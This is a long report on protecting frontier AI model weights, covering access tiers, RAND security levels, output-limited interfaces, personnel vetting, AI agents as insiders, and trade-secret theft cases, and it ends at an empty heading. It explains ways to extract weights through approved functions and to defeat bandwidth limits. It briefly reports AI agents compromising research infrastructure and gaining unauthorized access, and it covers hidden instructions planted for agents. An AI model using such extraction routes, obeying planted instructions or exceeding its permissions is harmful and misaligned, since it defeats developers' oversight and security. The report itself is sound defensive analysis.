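Researchers under pressure also find workarounds. One might keep an extra checkpoint in a forgotten folder, leave a session open all day or run a colleague's experiment under her own account. Each creates a path to the weights that the security team doesn't know about, so strict rules can leave a developer less safe than moderate ones. RAND recommends enforcing rules through software wherever possible instead of relying on people to follow them. That prevents some workarounds, but if many researchers attempt the same one, the developer probably needs to improve the approved way of doing that task.

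Recruitment may also suffer. A researcher with several job offers might refuse a company that screens her twice a year and records her sessions, and clearance rules could exclude good candidates because of their nationality. The developer can reduce this problem by reserving the strictest vetting for people who can copy frontier weights and letting others work on smaller models. This can't solve the problem entirely, because the most experienced researchers will often want to work on the best model.

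The controls also need staff to run them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that developers may lack staff with the experience or time to set up safeguards for outside evaluators. Sixty researchers would need far more support. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company, whichever is larger.

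### Reading one asset and controlling all of them

A researcher who copies the weights still can't reset passwords, create accounts or turn off the company's alarms. *Privileged Access Management*, from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB, counts access to data that ordinary users can't see as a possible sign of a privileged account, but adds that privileged accounts invariably have direct or indirect access to most or all of an organization's IT assets. By that definition, most researchers are not administrators.

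Copying a large model out of the company takes time, so if an alarm goes off, the security team can disable the researcher's account and stop the transfer. An identity administrator could be harder to stop, because they might silence the alarm or create another account. But once a complete copy has left, it no longer matters that the researcher's account had little power over other systems.

This objection is a good reason not to apply every rule for identity administrators to researchers. Nobody needs to check whether a researcher has changed the company's sign-in policy if she can't change it. The objection is a weaker reason to let her copy weights from an ordinary laptop. Microsoft offers a middle level for sensitive staff, with extra monitoring and faster responses to alerts, but it requires designated devices only for privileged accounts. The middle level is probably enough for a researcher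 who can't copy the weights. If she can copy them, it would do little to secure her everyday machine, which is the weakest part of her access.

The developer can also treat researchers as administrators only while they need full access. Suppose each of the 60 needs it for one week in six:

60 researchers ÷ 6 = 10 with full access at a time

If the 60 researchers took turns holding administrative access, an intruder would have to take over the account of someone who had access that week, and most researchers could use their usual machines most of the time. All 60 would still need vetting, since a state could recruit a researcher months before her turn. Giving all 60 permanent access would increase the top tier from 23 people to 83, even if the developer managed the researchers' workstations from its separate console.

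## The case for giving researchers constrained interfaces instead

A developer doesn't have to manage researchers as administrators if they can run experiments on a model without being able to read or copy its weights in full. An intruder who takes over a researcher's account can then misuse the model but can't steal its weights, so the developer has less reason to ban email and web browsing on the researcher's laptop. The restriction also protects against a researcher who decides to steal the weights.

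At SL3, RAND requires everyone who works with the weights to use a constrained interface. It offers three designs: functions that security staff have checked, arbitrary code with a limit on output, and unrestricted work on an isolated network. The security team can reject any of these as too weak or add others, but every copy of the weights has to be behind at least one. Checked functions don't protect the weights if the researcher using them can also open the checkpoint store.

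### Functions that security staff have checked

In this design, a researcher can use the weights only through functions that the security team has reviewed and judged hard to abuse. To test a model's answers, she needs only a function that takes text and returns text. Fine-tuning requires more, and RAND proposes two functions for it, available only to trusted researchers. They would work roughly like this:

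1. The researcher sends an input as embedding vectors, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words.
2. The model processes the input and returns the results from its final layer. This is a forward pass.
3. She calculates the loss on her own machine, using any measure of error she likes. She also calculates its gradients, which describe how the loss would change if each of the model's results changed slightly.
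4. She sends the gradients back. The model traces them backward through its layers and returns the gradients for her original input. This is backpropagation.

The backward step can also produce an adjustment for every weight, which the server could apply without showing it to her.

These functions still reveal something about the weights. A researcher who chooses the inputs to a single layer can recover its table of weights column by column, and one who chooses the gradients can recover it row by row. Recovering a frontier model's weights would be harder, because the model has many layers with other operations between them. But RAND lists preventing extraction through gradients and inference results as an open question even for the sealed devices it proposes at SL5, so a developer shouldn't assume that its reviewers can solve the problem at SL3.

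A function can be dangerous even if it doesn't copy weights in bulk. RAND warns that code that reads a single weight by its position is enough to steal the whole model, because a program can run it repeatedly. At a million weights a second, copying a model with 500 billion weights would take less than six days.

RAND adds that an engineer could also easily extract the weights with a function that runs the model with any loss she chooses and returns the result. Some ordinary losses include the weights themselves, for example to penalize large values. If her loss can refer to the weights, she can define it as the value of the first weight, then the second, and continue until she has them all.

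Summaries can leak weights too. Suppose a function returns the sum of any two or more consecutive weights a researcher selects. She can find weight 1 by subtracting the sum of weights 2 to 1,000 from the sum of weights 1 to 1,000. A reviewer who checked only that the function never returned a single weight might approve it. Reviewers have to work out what someone could learn from millions of calls, which takes different skills from ordinary code review.

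### Arbitrary code with a limit on output

RAND's design for researchers who need more freedom lets them run any code on the weights but restricts how much data can leave. A server has one connection that only accepts code and data, and another that only returns results, at no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. Nobody has to understand each experiment, because the limit applies whatever the code does. RAND suggests keeping the total output below 1 percent of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, the server stays well within that:

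400 kilobytes × 8,760 hours = 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35 percent of the model

The limit is less severe than it looks. RAND estimates that a person can read at most about 100 bits a second, or 45 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, one such server could supply almost nine people reading without a break.

RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher one gigabyte of output a month to use as she wishes. That is much more generous, especially if a thief needs only a 4-bit copy of the model, which takes up 250 gigabytes:

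One researcher: 250 gigabytes ÷ 12 gigabytes a year = about 21 years

Fifty researchers: 250 gigabytes ÷ 600 gigabytes a year = 5 months

A state has little use for a model that takes 21 years to copy, but it would probably wait five months for a frontier model. If the developer follows RAND's advice and assumes the model's effective size is a tenth of its size in memory, 50 researchers could copy it in two months.

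A state wouldn't have to recruit all 50. An intruder who controlled the identity provider could sign in as each of them, and one who controlled the quota system could raise his own allowance. A limit on the server's total output would slow both intruders if they couldn't change it too. Even if they used every account at the company, copying 250 gigabytes at 400 kilobytes an hour would take about 71 years.

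The total across all accounts therefore matters more than each person's quota. RAND recommends a hard limit, such as 50, on the number of accounts with a quota, but on a one-terabyte model those 50 quotas add up to 60 times RAND's 1 percent target. If all 100 people whom RAND would allow to use such a server had the same quota, they could remove 1.2 terabytes a year, more than the entire model.

A developer could set a total data allowance and divide it among its researchers. One percent of a terabyte, shared among 50 researchers over a year, gives each about 17 megabytes a month. Someone who read at 100 bits a second for eight hours every working day would get through about eight megabytes a month. The 17-megabyte allowance therefore covers everything a person can read, but not many images or much data for another program to process. RAND expects developers to need new tools that use the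 allowance efficiently and stop researchers from using up a month's worth by accident.

### Free work on an isolated network

For the most flexible research, RAND would let engineers run any code and see unlimited output on an isolated computer or network. The developer would disable every external connection, including USB and Bluetooth, and guards would make sure no storage device enters or leaves the room.

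This design relies on people being unable to carry much information out in their heads or on paper. At 5,000 characters per page, with each character standing for one 4-bit weight, a printed 250-gigabyte copy would fill 100 million pages. But a fingernail-sized memory card can hold the same copy, so the security of the weights depends on searching people at the door. RAND warns that it may become harder to make sure nobody is carrying a digital device, and considers this design more expensive than the others and harder to extend to many people.

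Popular debugging and interpretability tools, as researchers normally use them, meet none of RAND's three conditions because they give full access to the weights. Researchers could still run them in the isolated room, or on the output-limited server if they analyzed the results there and exported only the findings.

At SL4, researchers outside the protected site would have fewer options. RAND wants simple hardware on every connection to the site that would allow only inference and, if necessary, training or fine-tuning. A researcher outside could use some of these checked functions but probably couldn't send in arbitrary code. To run such code, she would have to work inside the site, much as she would on an isolated network.

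### Weight enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues combine elements of all three designs in their SL5 draft of March 2026. They propose a network with no connection to the outside world. Within it, smaller areas called weight enclaves hold the most sensitive models and every system that needs direct access to them. For these enclaves, the draft requires all code to be tested and signed, bans interactive coding and uses hardware to limit outgoing data.

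The hardware limit should hold even if an intruder has defeated the other defenses and nobody has noticed. Thiergart and colleagues give no figure for it, but tell each developer to set it so that stealing the model would take too long to be worthwhile, given the model's size and the attackers the developer expects. They acknowledge that this works only if the model is much larger than the results that have to leave the system.

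Researchers can work on the wider network, including from offices in other cities if those offices meet the same physical standards. A developer can use less of the enclave's outgoing bandwidth by combining results before sending them out or by removing a model's written reasoning from its answers. The protected model can also send out a short plan for an experiment for a less capable model on the wider network to carry out.

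Each enclave has to be in a single facility, and no network may connect it directly to another. Staff who need to move more data than the limit allows have to carry it on encrypted disks or similar media. Developers may therefore be unable to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some sites could exchange their training updates by disk once a day, but they call this speculative.

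The ban on interactive coding is probably the hardest rule for researchers to accept. A signed program can let them choose among prepared tests, but if it runs whatever commands they type, it is still an interactive coding tool. The draft allows faster experiments outside the enclaves, which helps researchers who can work with smaller models. It is less helpful to those studying the internal workings of the largest model, because the draft puts their work inside the enclave.

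### Bandwidth controls at Anthropic

At least one frontier developer has begun to limit how much data can leave the secure environments that hold its model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" that restrict this flow, and security systems can block traffic if its volume looks unusual. Anthropic expected eventually to set limits so low that even a thief who had broken into much of the company would struggle to copy the weights before someone noticed. It also thought it might one day have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

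| Limit | What it covers | Most that could leave a one-terabyte model's environment each year | Time to copy 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL3 example | One output-limited server | 3.5 gigabytes | 71 years |
| RAND, SL4 | All continuous connections out of a protected site | 50 gigabytes | 5 years |
| RAND, SL5 | Everything leaving an isolated network, including disks | 600 gigabytes | 5 months |
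| Thiergart and colleagues | Outgoing data from a weight enclave | Set by the developer | Set by the developer |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Secure environments that hold weights | Not published | Unknown |

RAND's limit is higher at SL5 than at SL4, but at SL5 several people have to review and approve anything that leaves the isolated network, and RAND expects this to happen rarely. SL5 also includes the SL4 measures, so the lower limit would still apply to continuous network connections.

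Anthropic's early controls relied more on detection than a low fixed limit on outbound traffic does. If a research environment normally sends out a terabyte a day, a thief who spread a 250-gigabyte copy over a month would increase that traffic by less than 1 percent, which an alarm for unusual volume might miss. With a low enough limit, the copy would take years even if nobody noticed the theft.

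Anthropic did not design these protections for the attacker assumed here. In 2025 it excluded from their scope both states that specifically targeted the company and insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process weights. These insiders would include many researchers. However, anyone who needed access to the weights themselves had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expired automatically.

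Unlike a rate limit, OpenAI's 2024 restrictions controlled where research data could go. The two methods complement each other, because a list of permitted destinations stops a thief from sending weights to his own server, and a rate limit still slows him if he takes control of a permitted destination.

Anthropic found that building its controls also improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions, because it had to learn how data normally left its systems. A developer that doesn't know this can't set a sensible limit, and may not even know where all its weights are. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart, the lead author of the SL5 draft, said that AI companies' researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, though she named no companies. A limit on a data center's connections wouldn't protect copies that had already left.

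### Which research still fits

Most tasks fit at least one of these designs, but often only if researchers move their analysis to where the weights are.

| Work | Design that suits it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model's answers | Checked functions | Few, because the output is text |
| Fine-tuning with an established method | Checked functions | The results from the final layer take up far more data than text |
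| Comparing checkpoints | Checked functions or an output-limited server | Reviewers have to exclude summaries that reveal single weights |
| Studying activations | Output-limited server | The full record is too large to take out |
| Tracing an unfamiliar numerical fault | Output-limited server or isolated network | The researcher can't list her questions in advance |
| Inventing a new training method | Isolated network, after tests on small models | The code changes too often for anyone to review each version |

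Suppose each layer of a model produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token. The final layer's results for one token then take up 20 kilobytes, so a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour would allow 20 tokens an hour, which is too slow for a researcher to fine-tune a model. If a developer wants both RAND's fine-tuning functions and a strict limit on total output, the researcher's side of the training program has to run inside the protected area too.

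Activations take up even more space. If the same model had 100 layers, recording the activations from all of them for a 1,000-token prompt would produce two gigabytes, twice a researcher's monthly quota. She would have to analyze them on the server and export a chart or a few pages of figures.

A limit on output hardly slows debugging. A researcher who examines 4,000 numbers while looking for a fault needs only eight kilobytes of output, and on RAND's server she can choose each query after seeing the last result. A weight enclave would prevent this unless someone had already signed a program that could run her queries, so its rule about signed code might delay her by days.

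These differences may partly explain why RAND's experts disagree about whether output limits are compatible with normal work. A low limit causes little trouble when the output goes to a person, but it is a serious obstacle when the output goes to another program, as it does in many training and research systems. Moving those programs behind the limit could take a lot of engineering. Thiergart said in her talk that nobody yet knew what a radically simpler set of training software would look like.

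The other objection is that output limits don't work, and it is strongest for small models. A 20-gigabyte model shrinks to about five gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so a researcher with a quota of one gigabyte a month could take it out alone in five months. RAND accepts that rate limits may stop being viable if much smaller models become dangerous. Volume limits also don't protect research secrets. As Thiergart pointed out, the idea behind an important improvement may be only a few lines of code, which a researcher can memorize. A constrained interface is a good reason to stop treating a researcher as an administrator of the weights, but she still needs some supervision if she knows how to build the next model.

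### Who runs the interface

The people who decide which functions are safe, set the output limit or choose who gets an account belong in the top tier. Any of them might be able to expose the weights, for example by approving a function that returns the weights one at a time. Anyone who can replace the interface's software or hardware belongs there too. Engineers who write new functions can stay outside the tier if they can't approve or release their own work.

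Moving its researchers out of the top tier left the invented developer with 23 people there, but that count excludes the staff who would run the researchers' interface. If the interface needs five, the tier grows to 28. Researchers on an isolated network can still read every weight, so the developer should vet and supervise them as administrators while they work there. If six of them use the network at a time, the total is 34, compared with 83 if all 60 researchers had permanent full access.

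The five administrators are a more obvious target than any one of the researchers they replaced, but they are also easier to watch. They should need to change the interface much less often than researchers change their experiments, so the developer has time for the two approvals and the security review that RAND requires for each change. RAND also wants skilled testers to keep attacking the interface. At SL4, a program placed beside the weights continually tries to copy itself and contact an outside address, while a human team looks for routes the program would miss.

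The interface will also need exceptions, particularly when a large training run fails and researchers can't find the cause with the approved functions. Giving a researcher direct access from her laptop would make her an administrator, which the interface was meant to prevent, on a machine without an administrator's protections. She should work on the problem from the isolated network instead, even if that delays the repair by several hours. The interface team can then decide whether to add a function for that kind of fault.

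## Grading staff and AI agents separately from systems

A state may want to recruit a researcher for what she knows, even if she can't copy the weights. If the developer ranks staff only by what their accounts control, it will treat her much like someone in sales. The developer could instead keep the tiers for technical control and add a separate trust scale that ranks each position by how much harm a dishonest person could do in it.

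US federal agencies already give many positions two ratings. When an agency rates a position's sensitivity to national security, federal regulations (eCFR) require it to give the position a separate risk rating.

### Sensitivity Levels and weight custodians

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues includes a trust scale for AI developers, with Sensitivity Levels from SenL-1 to SenL-5. The developer assigns a level to every position based on its access to protected models and security-critical infrastructure, and reviews that level each year, or sooner if the duties change significantly. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers weight custodians, who help approve operations on the weights.

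| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Obligations each level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A detailed background disclosure form | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement and acknowledgment of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same form | Closer than at SenL-2 | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | The form, plus interviews with the employee and references | Closer than at SenL-3 | Giving notice of travel, acknowledging two-person rules |
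| SenL-5 | The form, plus interviews with the employee and references | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving the company |

The developer repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and also when someone moves to a higher level or monitoring turns up a warning sign. Because the intervals differ so little, most of the extra protection at the higher levels has to come from the interviews, monitoring and obligations. RAND advises screening people with access to the weights every six months. For the invented developer's 28 permanent top-tier staff, that would mean 56 screenings a year, compared with about 26 at the draft's 13-month interval. Neither schedule would catch someone whom a state recruits the week after a screening.

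At least one of the two people who approve an operation on the weights must be a SenL-5 custodian. Under an ordinary two-person rule, two researchers or two pipeline administrators could approve each other's requests. Software can require the custodian's approval, or the developer can split a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone. The federal security controls that the draft builds on suggest rotating approval duties to make collusion harder. If requests were assigned randomly among five custodians, a bribed custodian would have a one-in-five chance of receiving any given request. His accomplice could keep trying, but most attempts would go to an honest custodian.

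The rule works only if the developer has vetted both people well. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) warns that careless personnel security would jeopardize multi-person control of a key that helps computers check that internet addresses are genuine. PTI manages the key under a contract with ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, and its staff carry out most key operations by hand. A state that has recruited a custodian could similarly look for a second approver at a lower, less carefully vetted level.

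The draft is stricter about protected areas, which it calls Red Zones. Only SenL-5 staff may enter one without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and suppliers' technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the developer logs what they do. A site staffed around the clock would need:

168 hours × 2 people ÷ 40 hours per person = 8.4 people

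That means at least nine SenL-5 staff per site, before allowing for holidays, sick leave or escort duty.

This rule may also defeat the purpose of having five levels. Red Zones include every office from which staff can use the isolated network, so a SenL-4 researcher would need an escort to work at her own desk. The developer would have to escort much of its research staff or raise them all to SenL-5. Against the SL4 attacker assumed here, it is probably enough to apply the escort rule where people can touch machines with readable weights, and in the isolated room where researchers work on the weights directly.

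### Four roles on both scales

Thiergart and colleagues describe the access that goes with the lowest and highest levels but leave the detailed definitions to a separate framework document. The levels in the following table are therefore estimates for a developer that has sealed its inference servers and manages its top-tier workstations from a separate console.

| Role | Place by technical control | Likely Sensitivity Level |
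|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researcher with a constrained interface | Below the top tier | SenL-3 or SenL-4 |
| Cluster administrator | Top tier | SenL-4 or SenL-5 |
| Inference operator | Below the top tier | SenL-2 or SenL-3 |
| Device-management administrator for top-tier workstations | Top tier | SenL-4 |

The interpretability researcher's grades differ most between the two scales. The draft also protects research that could help a rival build a comparable model, so the developer should vet her carefully even if it lets her keep her everyday laptop. If she later needs a week on the isolated network, the developer can change her permissions in minutes, but interviewing her references may take weeks. Her Sensitivity Level should therefore match the most sensitive access she is likely to need.

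The cluster administrator's tier and Sensitivity Level match as long as root on a node gives access to readable weights. If confidential computing works well enough for her to drop a tier, her Sensitivity Level should probably stay the same, because she could still sabotage a training run and may have access to the building.

A manager who looked only at access to models might rank the device-management administrator too low, at SenL-2. The draft's other criterion, access to critical infrastructure, should prevent this mistake if the developer has traced his control path to the weights.

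An inference operator on sealed servers ranks fairly low on both scales. But if the developer gives her root access during an outage, she has top-tier control with only ordinary vetting. Each technical tier therefore needs a minimum Sensitivity Level, and the developer should check that a person meets it before granting emergency access as well as when hiring.

A high level shouldn't bring extra permissions. An honest custodian may still open a malicious attachment, and an intruder who takes over his session can do whatever his account can do. Vetting doesn't protect against stolen accounts, which is the best reason to keep the scales separate. The main drawback is that the developer has to maintain two sets of records and keep them consistent. A company with 40 employees might find it easier to vet everyone to the same high standard and grade only their accounts.

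### What a private employer can't check

Thiergart and colleagues present their levels as the closest feasible private substitute for government clearances. They base the disclosure form on the SF-86, the US government's security clearance form, but a developer can check the answers only against sources a private company may lawfully use. It can't search intelligence files for an applicant's past meetings with a foreign intelligence service. They leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. A developer may need classified contracts, information from the government or new laws.

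The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later version of the draft's screening rule, describes two ways to screen staff. A formal partnership with the government would give the strongest assurance, but would need its participation and perhaps new legal authority. Developers could also use the Sensitivity Levels without the government, although its information would help them greatly. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program that would include personnel security along with hardware and software.

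Monitoring staff raises privacy problems that more careful monitoring can't solve. The federal controls list lasting resentment and conflicts with colleagues as possible warning signs. They also caution that using personnel records to look for such signs could raise significant privacy concerns, and they call for legal involvement. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the planned monitoring is feasible in California and Illinois, which have strict laws on personal data. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so the question affects much of their staff.

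Screening non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard is at least as difficult, and the draft doesn't settle how to do it. US law restricts employers from choosing staff by national origin or citizenship. There are exceptions for some jobs where a law or government contract requires it, but a company that creates its own clearance system may not qualify for them. A government partnership might clarify the legal position, but US clearances generally require citizenship, so a partnership could exclude experienced researchers whom a private system would keep.

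A rule that requires all staff to report foreign contacts can still burden some people more than others. A researcher who calls her parents in Shanghai every week may have far more to report than a colleague from Ohio, although she is no less honest. If she expects the reports to harm her career, she may stop making them, leaving the developer knowing less than it would under a milder rule. The developer could reduce this risk by asking only about contacts that are unusual or involve pressure, and by letting employees appeal decisions about their access.

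### Service accounts and AI agents

A service account, which is used by a program, gets a technical tier but no Sensitivity Level, because a program can't be interviewed. If the account can reach readable weights, everyone who can change its program, read its credentials or run other code under it needs the Sensitivity Level that goes with the top tier.

AI agents are harder to classify. An agent is a program in which a model chooses the next action, so its behavior depends on its instructions and on everything it reads while it works. Developers use agents to submit jobs, edit code and repair systems. An agent can act through its user's account, a shared service account or its own account.

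Running the agent under the researcher's account is simplest. The agent can't do anything she couldn't do, and the logs already show whose work it was. But the logs may not show whether she or the agent gave a command, and the agent gets all her permissions even if the task needs only one of them. A stranger may also be able to direct the agent by hiding instructions in a web page or code library that it reads. The SL5 draft requires developers to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it for such attacks, but Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available screening isn't sufficient against sophisticated attackers.

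An agent that runs under a shared service account has the same permissions no matter who is asking. That suits a repair agent that works at night, but it can give users powers they don't have themselves. Suppose the invented developer gives a repair agent root on the training nodes and lets all 60 researchers send it requests. Any of them could ask it to copy a file from a node's memory, perhaps calling it a crash report. If the agent can do this, the top tier grows from 28 people to 88, and the constrained interfaces no longer keep researchers away from the weights.

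The safest choice is to give each agent run its own account, which expires when the run ends. The agent would get a permission only if its user has it, the task requires it and the developer allows it for that model. Any agents it starts should get no more permissions than it has. The drawback is that the developer has to create and track thousands of short-lived accounts. The people who write the rules for these accounts could give an agent access to the model weights, so they belong in the top tier.

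### How many agents, and with what permissions

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, counting a workday as eight hours. That is about 25 hours of agent work per person per working day, or one agent running around the clock for each researcher. Before June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the total for people. At the mid-August ratio, the invented developer would have about 60 agents running at any moment. If they all used their researchers' accounts, they would roughly double the number of workers with researchers' permissions, and nobody would have vetted the new ones.

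The median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, while those of a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. An intruder who took over a heavy user's account could hide a lot of activity among the user's agents.

People still steer much of this work. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. But many needed none, and agents are taking on longer tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites an estimate by METR that Claude Mythos Preview can complete tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours. A researcher who hands over two days' work is unlikely to check every command.

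OpenAI gives less detail about permissions. It doesn't explain in that post whose accounts the agents use, although one of its job advertisements describes a team that governs access for both staff and AI agents. OpenAI does report that in August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, it required staff to run the model in higher-security research environments. The following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2 percent. Increases for other models offset about 85 percent of that drop. This suggests that a developer can restrict its most capable model without leaving its chips idle, though it doesn't show how much useful research was lost.

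Both companies also have evidence that agents can go beyond what their operators intend. OpenAI found in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes models that gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for those tests, so the tests are weaker evidence about agents in ordinary research. But in three of the incidents, the models reached the internet because of a configuration mistake, which is a good reason to limit agents through several independent controls.

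### Keeping agents away from readable weights

The SL5 draft keeps experiments run by AI models outside the weight enclaves, on confined machines with limited privileges. A protected model can therefore write the code for an experiment without that code running in the enclave that holds its weights. Thiergart and colleagues expect automated AI research to be a main use of this arrangement.

They also describe a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct insider threat. Many defenses against states should also help against this threat, but the current draft has no measures specific to it, and its Sensitivity Levels apply to positions rather than models. The developer should therefore treat every agent as an unvetted insider. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology considers it likely that AI will automate AI research before developers reach SL5, so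 the developer may have to do this before the draft's other protections exist.

Agents that edit code can usually stay below the top tier if they only propose changes. They shouldn't approve changes to code that runs beside the weights. If two engineers each let an agent act for them, one agent could propose a change and the other approve it. Both agents might run the same model, in which case a hidden instruction that misled one would probably mislead the other. Thiergart and colleagues warn about code written to deceive AI reviewers. Both approvals should therefore come from people, who confirm them with a hardware key that no agent can touch.

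Repair work will probably create the most pressure for exceptions. OpenAI's staff report that agents are very good at troubleshooting research infrastructure, and one team has stopped holding help sessions for researchers. An agent that reads filtered logs and suggests a fix needs few permissions, but one that applies the fix may need root access. If the node holds readable weights, that access would put the agent and everyone who can instruct it in the top tier. The developer can instead let the agent restart or replace a machine through a few fixed commands, and have a cluster administrator review and run anything else.

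## Who has taken secrets so far, and with what access

In the best-documented thefts of AI secrets, engineers copied files they already had access to for their work. Outside attackers have tended to look for accounts that held keys or had control over other people's data. The two kinds of case test different parts of the competing classifications.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centers where it trains and runs AI models. His job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software that coordinates it and the models it supports. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which describes the 2024 indictment, he began uploading Google's secrets to a personal Google Cloud account on May 21, 2022. Prosecutors alleged that he pasted material from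 Google's files into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Google's data loss prevention software, which is meant to catch company data leaving the network, did not detect the uploads.

The uploads continued for about a year. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, then more than 1,000 in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. By the trial they had evidence of more than 2,000 stolen pages. Their contents included the design of Google's AI chips and network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

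Google found out because of Ding's public activities. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that Google locked him out of its network in late 2023, after learning that he had presented his own startup to investors in China. The indictment dates his appearance at an investor conference in Beijing to November 24, 2023, 18 months after the first upload. He had also spent almost five months in China raising money for a different company, which had offered to make him chief technology officer. Prosecutors alleged that while he was away in December 2023, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make him appear to be at work.

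A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). But in August he acquitted Ding of espionage, finding that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give it the secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* reports that the standard range was zero to six months.

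Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), and the Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). So far, the courts have found a theft for private gain. That makes Ding a good example of the insider in RAND's SL3 and weaker evidence about the state operations in SL4, although a state that recruited someone with his access could have obtained the same documents.

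Neither view of tier zero would have protected the documents Ding took, because he didn't need any control over Google's identity systems and the documents contained no route to readable weights. His lawyers argued that Google had not properly protected its secrets, claiming that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents. The jury still convicted him, but if the number is right, Google could not have put everyone with the same access on a locked-down workstation.

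A trust scale would have done more. Ding could still have lied under the SL5 draft's rules on second jobs, foreign contacts and travel, but Google would have had specific statements to check against his absence and his public role at another company.

### xAI's claims against Xuechen Li

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers, who had helped develop and train its Grok models. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he had access to components across the company's entire technology stack, and on July 25 he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. xAI alleges that he renamed and compressed the files first, and that he deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later and had already accepted a job at OpenAI.

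xAI says that Li admitted the copying in a handwritten document, with his lawyer present. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology* reports that xAI discovered it in routine security reviews after he left and that he made the admission at meetings on August 14 and 15. If so, the company noticed within about three weeks. That is much faster than Google, but still long enough for Li to have passed the files to someone else.

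Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, a law firm's account of a related suit, gives more detail. xAI alleges that Li uploaded all of Grok's source code to his personal iCloud and GitHub accounts. It accuses another engineer of copying the code for its inference clusters over AirDrop, Apple's wireless file transfer, and a finance executive of taking its plan for expanding its data centers. The executive's case suggests that someone with no technical power may also hold a valuable secret.

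The court in Li's case issued a temporary restraining order, which Beck Reed Riden describes as finding that xAI was likely to succeed, a preliminary judgment rather than a verdict. xAI also sued OpenAI, and that suit failed twice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin found the alleged hiring practices routine and did not allow xAI to amend its complaint again. Her ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct, so it doesn't settle whether Li took the code.

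xAI also says that it allowed only a small group to see Grok's code, limited transfers out of the company and monitored unusual downloads. It has a reason to make these protections sound strong, because trade secret law requires a company to take reasonable measures. But if they worked as xAI describes and Li still took everything, then a short access list and an alarm did not stop one trusted engineer with a laptop.

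### Other suits over departing staff

Two further suits show other kinds of access, though they come from companies whose main business isn't AI models. X Corp., the social media company, accuses its former head of infrastructure optimization of copying 6 million lines of source code to USB drives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Sues Former Engineer Alleging Trade Secret Theft* (2025). She seems to be the most senior infrastructure engineer in any of these suits, yet the alleged copying required only read access to the code and a laptop that accepted USB drives.

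In its July 2026 suit, Apple claims that an iPhone engineer, Chang Liu, kept his company MacBook when he left for OpenAI and used a software bug to continue accessing Apple's file servers (The Straits Times, *‘LOL, I found out I can access the network storage’*). Apple also alleges that a former colleague helped him get more information through her own laptop. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets. If Apple is right about the bug, the case seems to support the narrow view's priorities, because the fault lay in a system that should have ended Liu's access.

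OpenAI, in turn, claims that a former employee gave Apple information about an unreleased AI product (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*). It made the claim in October 2026 while asking the court for time to investigate, so this is the least tested of these allegations.

### Outsiders with stolen accounts

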